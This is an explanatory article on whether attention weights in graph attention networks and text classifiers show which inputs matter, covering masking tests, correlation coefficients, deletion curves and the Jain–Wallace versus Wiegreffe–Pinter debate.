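# Testing whether attention weights show which inputs matter: masking inputs and correlating attention with changes in performance

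## Graph attention and the claim that it shows importance

A neural network computes attention weights as it runs, and each weight sets how much of one part of the input goes into the next step of the calculation. Because each weight belongs to a particular word of a text or node of a graph, people often read the weights as a ranking of what mattered to the model. One way to test that reading is to mask inputs, by removing them or replacing them with something uninformative, and measure how much the model's performance changes. If the reading is right, masking a heavily weighted input should reduce performance more than masking a lightly weighted one, so the weights should correlate with the drops in performance. Graph neural networks suit this test well because their attention weights attach to separate parts of the graph that an experimenter can remove.

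### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a research paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) used one such dataset, Cora, as a benchmark. Cora has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics and comes with 1,433 numbers recording the words in it. The task is to predict the topics, and only 140 papers, twenty per topic, are labeled during training.

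Papers tend to cite others on their own topic, so a graph neural network can classify a paper using information passed along the citation edges as well as the paper's own words. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out the general scheme, which covers many earlier models as special cases. In each layer, every neighbour sends a node a vector, called a message. The node adds the messages and computes a new description of itself from the sum and its old description. After one layer, a paper's description includes information from the papers it cites and those that cite it, and after two layers it also includes information from their neighbours. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a node's description after L layers depends on exactly what lies within L steps of it.

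Using the edges greatly improves accuracy on Cora. In the comparison by Veličković and colleagues, a network that uses only the words classifies 55.1% of the test papers correctly. A graph convolutional network, which averages neighbours with fixed weights that depend only on how many edges each node has, classifies 81.5% correctly.

### One graph attention layer

A graph attention network replaces the fixed weights with learned ones. Let $h_i$ be the vector that describes node $i$, the receiver, and $h_j$ the vector of a neighbour $j$. The layer multiplies every node's vector by the same learned matrix $W$, and $Wh_j$ is the message from $j$. It then computes an attention score for each neighbour:

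$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [Wh_i \,\|\, Wh_j]\right)$$

The double bar joins the two vectors end to end, $a$ is a learned vector that turns the result into a single number, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Scores can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 over the neighbourhood $N_i$:

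$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Finally the layer scales each message by its weight, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

Suppose a paper P has four neighbours, A, B, C and D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Equal steps in the score produce very unequal steps in the weight. The weights are also relative to one neighbourhood, so 0.10 is low for a paper with three neighbours but high for one with a hundred.

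In practice a single edge has many attention weights. A head is one copy of the calculation, with its own $W$ and $a$. Each layer in the network has its own heads, usually several, and joins or averages their outputs. The Cora model of Veličković and colleagues has eight heads in its first layer and one in its second, and each citation link carries messages in both directions, so one link has eighteen weights. Anyone who wants a single number per link has to combine them. For their picture of Cora, Veličković and colleagues summed the first layer's weights over all eight heads and both directions. According to Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, most later work on explaining graph networks averages over the layers.

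Graph attention networks also give every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so part of the weight goes to the paper's own words. If P's score for itself is 1, the weight of A falls from 0.64 to 0.52 although nothing about A has changed. The self-loop can take most of the total weight. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) proved for a simplified family of random graphs that attention can put far more weight on self-loops than on other edges, which lets the model almost ignore the graph when the edges are mostly noise.

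### The claim and its appeal

The claim being tested is that inputs with larger attention weights are more important. It dates from the introduction of graph attention, when Veličković and colleagues wrote that the scores "indicate the *importance* of node j's features to node i". They were more cautious about the trained model's weights, writing that interpreting them properly would require knowledge of the dataset's domain, and they left that for future work.

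Researchers have understandable reasons for reading attention weights as importance. The weights need no extra computation, because the model already produces them, whereas a dedicated explanation method such as GNNExplainer must first learn a mask over the edges. They also sum to 1, so they look like shares of the credit, and they are easy to draw, with thicker lines for heavier edges. The formula gives the claim some support too, since a weight near zero effectively removes a message from that head in that layer. A large weight is weaker evidence that a message matters, because the weight is multiplied by the message and the resulting sum still has to pass through the rest of the network.

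Unequal weights do help the model. On a dataset of protein interactions, Veličković and colleagues trained the same architecture twice, once with learned attention and once with every neighbour weighted equally. The learned version scored 0.973 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the equal version scored 0.934. This is evidence that the learned weights help as a whole, but a network could gain these 3.9 points even if its weights didn't rank individual neighbours correctly.

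Researchers disagree about whether the ranking shows importance. Bahi calls the weights "a first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability", and *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that they are unreliable as attributions, citing among other work a dispute over text models that began in 2019. In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved that the standard layer ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiver. Shin and colleagues argue that attention explains graph networks well, but that crude averaging over layers makes the explanations worse.

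### What "important" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "important", which can mean at least three things. Suppose a trained model assigns paper P the topic "neural networks", and A is one of P's neighbours. A is important to the model's *output* if the probability the model gives that topic would change a lot without A. It is important to the model's *accuracy* if the model would make more mistakes without it. It is important *in the data* if knowing about A would help anyone predict P's topic, whatever method they used.

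An input can have a large effect on a model's output and still make the model less accurate. If P is about reinforcement learning and A led the model to the wrong answer, removing A changes the output a lot and improves accuracy. Measuring accuracy also requires labels for the papers' true topics, which aren't needed to measure a change in output.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, give exact definitions that separate accuracy from the data. Let $Y$ be the true label, $\ell$ a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), $X_S$ a chosen subset of the inputs, and $f_S$ the trained model with all other inputs averaged out. The predictive power that this model draws from the subset is

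$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)]$$

or, in words, the amount by which access to the subset lowers the model's average loss, starting from a model with no inputs at all. For the data themselves, Covert and colleagues put the best possible predictor in place of the trained one:

$$v(S) = \min_{\hat{y}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat{y}, Y)] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_S), Y)]$$

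The two quantities match in certain cases where the trained model is optimal. Otherwise they may differ, and duplicated information alone can cause this. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of a dataset that lists people's height in both centimetres and inches. The columns are equally informative, but a model may rely on one and ignore the other.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same split in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. A method that credits only the inputs a model uses gave body mass index no credit, while a method that follows correlations in the data gave it some, because it correlates with inputs the model used. They argue that the choice of method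 should depend on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know which inputs affect the bank's model, whereas a biologist wants to know which genes affect the outcome. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the method that follows correlations recovered more of the 40.

Work on graph attention uses "importance" in both senses. Shin and colleagues want an edge's score to reflect how much it contributes to the trained model's calculation. Fountoulakis and colleagues count edges as important if, for example, they join nodes of the same class, which is a property of the data rather than of a trained model. They prove that no attention mechanism can reliably tell these edges from the others when the two classes' features lie close together. When the features are far enough apart for attention to pick out the same-class edges, the features alone are enough to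 classify every node.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which applies graph attention to industrial control systems, repeats the objection that weights learned purely from data need not match the physical or causal relationships in a plant and can mislead its operators. Masking inputs to a trained model cannot show whether the weights match those relationships, because it measures only the effect on the model's output or accuracy, whichever the experimenter records.

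### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They think it is dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used.

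An explanation's usefulness also doesn't prove that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached those answers.

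Attention weights on a citation graph run this risk. A drawing in which thick lines join papers on the same topic would look right to anyone who knows the field, even if the model had based its predictions on the papers' own words. Human studies do not resolve this problem. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) describes a study in which attention did not raise people's trust more than other explanations did, and notes that the study did not examine whether attention reflects the model's computation, which is a much stronger requirement.

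Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of built-in interpretability, including those made for attention, need testing like any other claim. They also ask that tests of faithfulness avoid human judgements of quality and human-made labels, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to graphs. Several benchmarks score an explanation by its overlap with a pattern the designers planted in the graph. Nerini and colleagues object that the model may have learned to use a different pattern, in which case a faithful explanation scores lower than one that matches the planted pattern. By this standard, a masking test that records the model's output is better than one that counts correct answers, because the count depends partly on the labels.

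Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must fail on some inputs, and a single counterexample proves little. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, and a correlation coefficient is one way to do that.

### Three correlation coefficients

A correlation coefficient is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers vary together. The example here uses the four neighbours of paper P again, leaving the self-loop aside, and assumes that cutting each link in turn lowers the probability of the predicted topic by the following invented amounts.

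| Neighbour | Attention weight | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It multiplies each pair's differences from the two averages, adds up the products and divides by the spread of both lists. Because it uses the sizes of the numbers, one extreme value can dominate the result. The correlation here is only 0.24.

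Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, where the largest number in each list ranks first, the next second, and so on. It equals 1 whenever both lists have the same order, whatever the gaps between their numbers. In the example, only A and B swap places, so the coefficient is 0.80.

Kendall's correlation between two lists is the number of pairs of items that are in the same order in both lists, minus the number that are in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs are in the same order, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

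The same data can look weakly or strongly related depending on the correlation coefficient, and even the two rank correlations, Kendall's and Spearman's, are on different scales. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.66 and a Spearman correlation of 0.79 for the same comparison of evaluation measures. If one study's Kendall figure is lower than another study's Spearman figure, that doesn't show that attention did worse in the first study.

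The meaning of a correlation also depends on what the attention weights are compared with. *GraphToolbox* (2026), a framework for comparing graph networks as forecasters, includes a model of electricity demand in the French regions. The model's attention weights have a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with a set of similarity weights between regions. The similarity weights were an input to the attention calculation, so the correlation shows that attention followed them, but not whether the forecast depended on the regions with high similarity weights. The forecasting error was almost the same with the similarity weights (1,157 megawatts) as without them (1,155 megawatts).

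## The masking test step by step

A masking test yields a correlation only at the end of a procedure with eight steps, and the experimenter has a choice to make at nearly every one. On a graph attention network the procedure is this:

1. Train the model, or several copies of it from different random starting points.
2. Run it on test data and store the attention weights.
3. Combine the weights over heads, layers and examples until each unit has one number. A unit can be an edge, a node, a class of nodes or a time step.
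4. Rank the units by that number.
5. Mask one unit, or the *k* highest-ranked units together.
6. Rerun the trained model on what remains, or train a new model without the masked units.
7. Record the change in output or performance, called the removal effect.
8. Restore the units, repeat steps 5 to 7 for the others, and correlate the removal effects with the attention numbers.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, applied this procedure to text classifiers. They removed one word at a time, reran the model and measured how far its class probabilities moved, using the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so a shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 counts as 0.3. For each text, they then computed a Kendall correlation between the words' attention weights and these distances.

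### A node with three neighbours

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a single layer with one head, where each message is a plain number. Let node Q have neighbours X, Y and Z, with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and messages of 2, 1 and 5. Without a self-loop or a nonlinear function, Q's output is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.0$$

The experimenter now sets one message at a time to zero and leaves all the weights unchanged. This kind of masking is called message suppression.

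| Neighbour | Attention weight | Message | Output without the message | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The neighbours rank X, Y, Z by attention and X, Z, Y by removal effect. Z has the smallest weight, but its message is so large that it contributes more to the output than Y does. Spearman's correlation between the two lists is 0.5, Kendall's is 0.33 and Pearson's is 0.81. With three neighbours, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of all possible orders give 0.5 or higher, so a real test needs many more units. The result also depends on the kind of masking. Structural deletion, which removes the edge from the graph and recomputes the remaining weights, would give different removal effects for the same node.

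### One number per unit

Experimenters reduce an edge's weights to one number in different ways. In *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) use only the last layer. Their model estimates how a vehicle has moved between two laser scans, and each weight in that layer scales one candidate match between points in the two scans. They test classes of object, such as poles, fences and sidewalks. For each class, they add up the attention and divide by the number of points, since otherwise a class could rank high just because it has more points.

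Shin and colleagues compare two ways of combining an edge's attention weights across layers. The first averages them. The second takes every route by which the edge's message can reach the node that the model is classifying, multiplies the edge's weight by the weights further along the route, and adds up the products. In their example, an edge into that node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer message has to pass through the node's self-loop in the second layer, which has a weight of 0.25. The second method therefore gives the edge 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas the average is 0.575.

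Attention weights sum to 1 within each node's neighbourhood, so weights from different nodes need adjusting before they can be ranked together. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that forecasts demand on 500 feeders, the local lines of a power grid, each linked to about ten others. The network weighted each feeder's neighbours almost equally, and the weights had a correlation of 0.94 with one divided by the number of neighbours. A single ranking of all 5,000 edges would mostly have sorted the feeders by how many neighbours they had, so Campagne and colleagues ranked edges separately within each feeder.

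*GraphToolbox* handles the same problem in its model of French electricity demand by rescaling the weights. If region $i$ has $m_i$ neighbours and neighbour $j$ receives a share $s_{ij}$ of the attention on them, the number to rank is

$$m_i s_{ij} - 1$$

which is zero for an equal share. A share of 0.5 scores 0 in a region with two neighbours and 1.5 in a region with five. Regions with a single neighbour drop out of the test, because that neighbour's share is always 1.

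The number of trained models also matters. *GCN-SE* (Fan, Yao and Joe-Wong, 2021) studies graphs that change over time, with one attention weight for each time step, and averages the weights over several training runs. *GraphToolbox* averages both the weights and the removal effects over three training runs, because the ranking of removal effects varied much more between runs than the ranking by attention did.

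On an undirected graph, the experimenter must also decide whether to rank and mask an edge's two directions separately or to add their scores and mask them together. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) found that this choice can change the outcome of a comparison between rankings. They recommend that researchers report the choice, the kind of masking, the output they measured and the class whose score they followed.

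### Masking, rerunning and measuring

Experimenters can mask at almost any stage of the calculation. In the French demand model, *GraphToolbox* replaces a region's inputs with their average over the test year. Panagiotaki and colleagues mask every node of a class in the input graph. In a separate experiment, they set the class's attention weights to zero in the last layer.

Shin and colleagues mask an edge by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax. They do this to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that come from deleting edges and to keep the weights summing to 1, as in normal use. However, a score of zero does not remove the edge. In the earlier example, paper P's neighbours A, B, C and D had scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Masking A would lower its weight from 0.64 to 0.20, masking C would change nothing, and masking D would raise its weight from 0.03 to 0.08.

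The usual next step is to rerun the same trained model, but Fan and colleagues retrain. They place the averaged attention weights in a simpler baseline network and freeze them, set the weight of one time step to zero, and train the baseline from scratch. If $m$ is its accuracy with all the weights in place and $m_k$ its accuracy without time step $k$, the importance of that time step is

$$I_k = m - m_k$$

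Because training is partly random, the procedure is repeated at least 20 times. The removal effect is measured on a different network from the one that produced the attention weights, and this network may have learned to do without the missing time step.

Campagne and colleagues separate the two networks further. They use the attention network only to rank edges, then fit a new network for each feeder, with the feeder's own data and the average of its selected neighbours' data as inputs. Their result depends on this second stage. When they trained a different kind of graph network on the selected edges, they could no longer reliably tell the high-attention selection from the others.

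The removal effect can be a change in output or a change in performance. Shin and colleagues record three changes in output: the fall in the predicted class's probability, the change in how evenly the probabilities are spread, and whether the predicted class changes. Because the third is a yes-or-no result, they report a probability instead of a correlation. It is the chance that an edge whose masking changes the prediction has a higher attention number than an edge whose masking doesn't. Random attention numbers would give 0.5.

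Panagiotaki and colleagues measure performance as the error in the vehicle's estimated rotation and position. They take the absolute change in this error, so an improvement counts as much as an equal deterioration. They correlate this change with the Jensen-Shannon distance between the attention distributions before and after masking, rather than with the attention weight itself. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and they use it to estimate how much a class contributed to the total attention.

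Finally, the experimenter decides which units go into one correlation. Jain and Wallace compute one correlation for each text and then average them. *GraphToolbox* pools 24 edges from eight regions, which the rescaling makes possible. Fan and colleagues correlate over time steps, and the datasets in their test have only ten or twelve steps.

### Correlations, top-k tests and deletion curves

Masking one unit at a time, as in the example of Q, tests the whole ranking, but it requires a rerun for every unit and cannot detect effects that appear only when several units are missing. A top-*k* test masks the *k* highest-ranked units together, then *k* random units, then the *k* lowest-ranked, and compares the drops in performance. The random set is needed because masking any *k* units may reduce performance somewhat.

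Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, run this test on a model that forecasts influenza activity from 36 weeks of health data and accompanying text. They mask one to twelve weeks at a time and record the rise in squared error. If attention shows which weeks matter, masking the most attended weeks should raise the error more than masking random ones, and masking the least attended weeks should raise it least.

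The three sets need to differ only in their attention. Panagiotaki and colleagues mask the top three classes, the top five and a random three, but they rely mainly on masking single classes, because the larger sets remove so many points that the number removed accounts for part of the change in error. Campagne and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same share of every feeder's edges (half, a quarter or a tenth) in the high-attention, random and low-attention versions.

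A ranking can pass a top-*k* test and still contain mistakes. For node Q with *k* = 1, suppressing the top-ranked message lowers the output by 1.2, suppressing a random one lowers it by 0.67 on average, and suppressing the bottom-ranked one lowers it by 0.5. With *k* = 2, the figures are 1.5, 1.33 and 0.8. Both times, the drop is largest for the top-ranked messages and smallest for the bottom-ranked ones, as expected, even though attention ranks Y and Z in the wrong order.

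A deletion curve extends the top-*k* test to every *k*. The experimenter removes units one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output after each removal. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a faithful ranking should make the curve fall faster than a random order would, though the curve also depends on what value replaces the deleted inputs. For Q, the attention ranking gives outputs of 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the ranking by removal effect gives 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. With straight lines joining the points, the area under the curve is 2.3 for attention and 2.1 for removal effect, against an average of 3.0 for random orders. Attention does much better than chance here because it ranks X first.

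The details of the curve vary between studies. Di Mauro and colleagues plot the fall in output, so a larger area means a larger effect, and stop after removing half the edges. They track the score of the class the model predicted before masking, even if its prediction later changes. Nerini and colleagues draw many curves from random orders and count how often the output on the ranked curve is lower than on a random one.

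An experimenter can also start from an empty graph and add units, highest-ranked first, in which case a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) uses this version for graph nodes. With $M$ nodes in the order $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(M)}$ and $f$ the model's output for the correct label, its score is the average output along the way:

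$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\{m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(i)}\})$$

It pairs this with a pruning test, where the goal is to remove nodes in the order that changes the output least, so the least relevant nodes should go first.

Any such curve follows a single order, but sometimes no single order gives the most damaging set of neighbours for every *k*. Suppose two neighbours carry the same vital information, so that the model needs only one of them, and a third adds a little information of its own. Removing the third does the most damage when *k* = 1, but removing the two duplicates does the most damage when *k* = 2, so no ranking is right for both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) connects this problem to the common assumption that a model's output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. Under that assumption, one ranking does give the most damaging set of every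 size.

### Four premises

*Order in the Court* (2021) uses the name "agreement as evaluation" for the practice of judging attention by its correlation with other importance measures, and traces it to Jain and Wallace. Later researchers have used such correlations to score new ways of processing attention weights as well as to test the weights themselves. To get from a high correlation to the conclusion that attention shows which inputs matter, an experimenter needs four premises:

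1. **The number ranked is the attention that counts.** This is false if, for example, averaging over layers gives a high number to an edge whose message the later layers almost discard.
2. **Masking takes out that input and nothing else.** This is false if masking also changes the weights of the remaining neighbours, or produces an input unlike any the model met in training.
3. **The change in performance measures importance.** This is false if two neighbours carry the same information, because masking either one alone then changes little, however much the model relies on what they share.
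4. **Agreement between the two rankings shows that attention tracks importance.** This is false if some other property accounts for both rankings, as recency might in the influenza model, where the weeks with the most attention in one part of the model were mostly the latest ones.

The first three premises matter just as much when the correlation is low, because a fault in the combined weights, the masking or the performance measure could have caused the low result. An experimenter who concludes from it that attention does not show importance is assuming that all three were sound.

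## The dispute over attention in text classifiers

Jain and Wallace drew that conclusion in 2019 from low correlations in text models, starting a dispute that still shapes how researchers test attention. Their models were small by today's standards. An encoder turned each word of a text into a vector called a hidden state, a single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and a classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum. Each word had exactly one attention weight, so the weights didn't need to be combined across heads and layers.

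Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at each word also holds information about other words. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that processes each word on its own. They trained models on seven two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary records diabetes. They also trained models on question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 words to almost 2,200 across the datasets.

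### Weak correlations in recurrent models

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures: the effect of removing each word (the leave-one-out effect) and the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. These are some of the average Kendall correlations, with a range where they differ between classes:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | BiLSTM, gradient | Simple encoder, gradient |
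|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.30 means that attention and leave-one-out rank about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant for almost every film review, but the reviews average 179 words, and in a long text even a weak correlation is significant.

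The simple encoder's attention agreed much better with both measures. Its correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average than the BiLSTM's. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weaker agreement, because an attention weight applies to a hidden state while masking removes a word. In a review that contains the word "waste", the hidden states of nearby words may also contain information about it, so a high weight on "movie" could partly reflect "waste". Messages in a graph network mix information in the same way from the second layer on.

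### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this mismatch by masking hidden states instead of words. In a trained model, they set an attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, whereas message suppression leaves the others unchanged. Rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking towards zero in a way that did not occur during training. Their test is easier for attention to pass, because the weights only have to rank the attention layer's own inputs correctly, whatever those inputs contain.

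Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others first combined the words into sentences, and in those models Serrano and Smith masked whole sentences.

When one item was masked at a time, attention weights were a fairly good guide to which items mattered. Masking the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than masking a random item, and most exceptions were near-ties in attention. Many of the differences in effect were tiny, though, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. For the recurrent models that attended to sentences, in 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, masking the top sentence changed the predicted class and masking a random one did not. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither masking changed the class, although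 these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith therefore masked items cumulatively, from the highest-ranked down, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few items. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but a review of 16 sentences has 65,535 possible sets. They instead compared attention with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by the product of gradient and weight.

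Removing words in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but usually later than removing them in order of gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The encoder also affected how many words had to be removed. Models that attended to hundreds of words through a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until a large share of the words had been removed, whatever the order. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder used only each word's close neighbours. They changed sooner still in models without an encoder, where the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

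The gradient has an advantage in this test because it is computed from the same output whose change the test measures. But in 14 of the 24 models, masking the item ranked highest by the gradient changed the decision less often than masking the item ranked highest by attention. One likely reason is that the gradient doesn't reflect the size of the attention weight, so the item it ranks highest can have a weight close to zero, and removing that item changes almost nothing.

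### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace had a second argument, which did not involve masking. If attention weights explain a prediction, they reasoned, then very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They first kept the hidden states and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. The output often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights $\tilde{\alpha}$, as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$, that leave the output $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged:

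$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here has a maximum of 0.69, and TVD is the total variation distance. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", yet the model gave the same prediction. For many texts, the search reached a JSD close to the maximum. The clearest exception was texts about patients with diabetes, probably because the predictions there depend on a few telltale words.

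A small invented example shows why it is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction. Suppose three hidden states push the classifier's score by 3, 3 and 0, and their weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 2.7. Swapping the first two weights leaves the score at 2.7, although a different word now has the highest weight and so appears most important. A recurrent encoder spreads information over many hidden states, so states with nearly the same effect on the score are common.

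Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's search treats the attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. A real model computes the weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, and perhaps no trained model would produce the adversarial weights. The search also had too much freedom, because Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights separately for every text. An average film review has 179 weights to adjust, while a two-way classifier's output is a single number.

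Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models, each of which had to work for a whole dataset. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards unusual attention. On the film reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still scored 0.905 on F1, against 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, F1 had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690 by the time the divergence reached 0.646. Adversarial models do exist for some tasks, then, but Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how freely attention can move. When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the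 method to question answering and language inference, training failed to produce different attention there.

Some variation in attention weights between training runs is also normal. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these models that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable. On short sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), attention was surprisingly stable.

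Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately, and forced it to use frozen weights from another source. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
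| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are far from arbitrary. This is evidence that the heavily weighted words matter in the data, because they help a different model predict the label, but it doesn't show whether the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on them. The adversarial film-review model shows that the words a model weights heavily can differ greatly from those its predictions depend on. It classified reviews as well as the original did, but its attention weights were a poor guide for other models.

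### What each side wanted from an explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, in which the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They took this to mean that the weights should agree with other measures of importance and that very different weights should not produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. If users want a plausible account of a prediction, a rival account doesn't make the first one false, and only people can judge how plausible it is. If users want faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that rival weights are a problem and say their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several sufficient reasons, though they would want a model to highlight all of them.

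The adversarial argument has a weakness even by the standard of faithfulness. An adversarial model is a different model, and its attention weights may accurately describe its own calculation without showing that the original model's weights misdescribe the original. Masking is more direct because it intervenes on the original model. In the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not focus on them, so they left the masking result unchallenged.

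### Objections to the correlation test

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks is relevant to the correlations. They retrained the models with equal attention weights in place of learned ones. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on another news dataset. They set the last two datasets aside, arguing that attention cannot explain a model that doesn't need it. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest leave-one-out correlations on the hockey and baseball posts.

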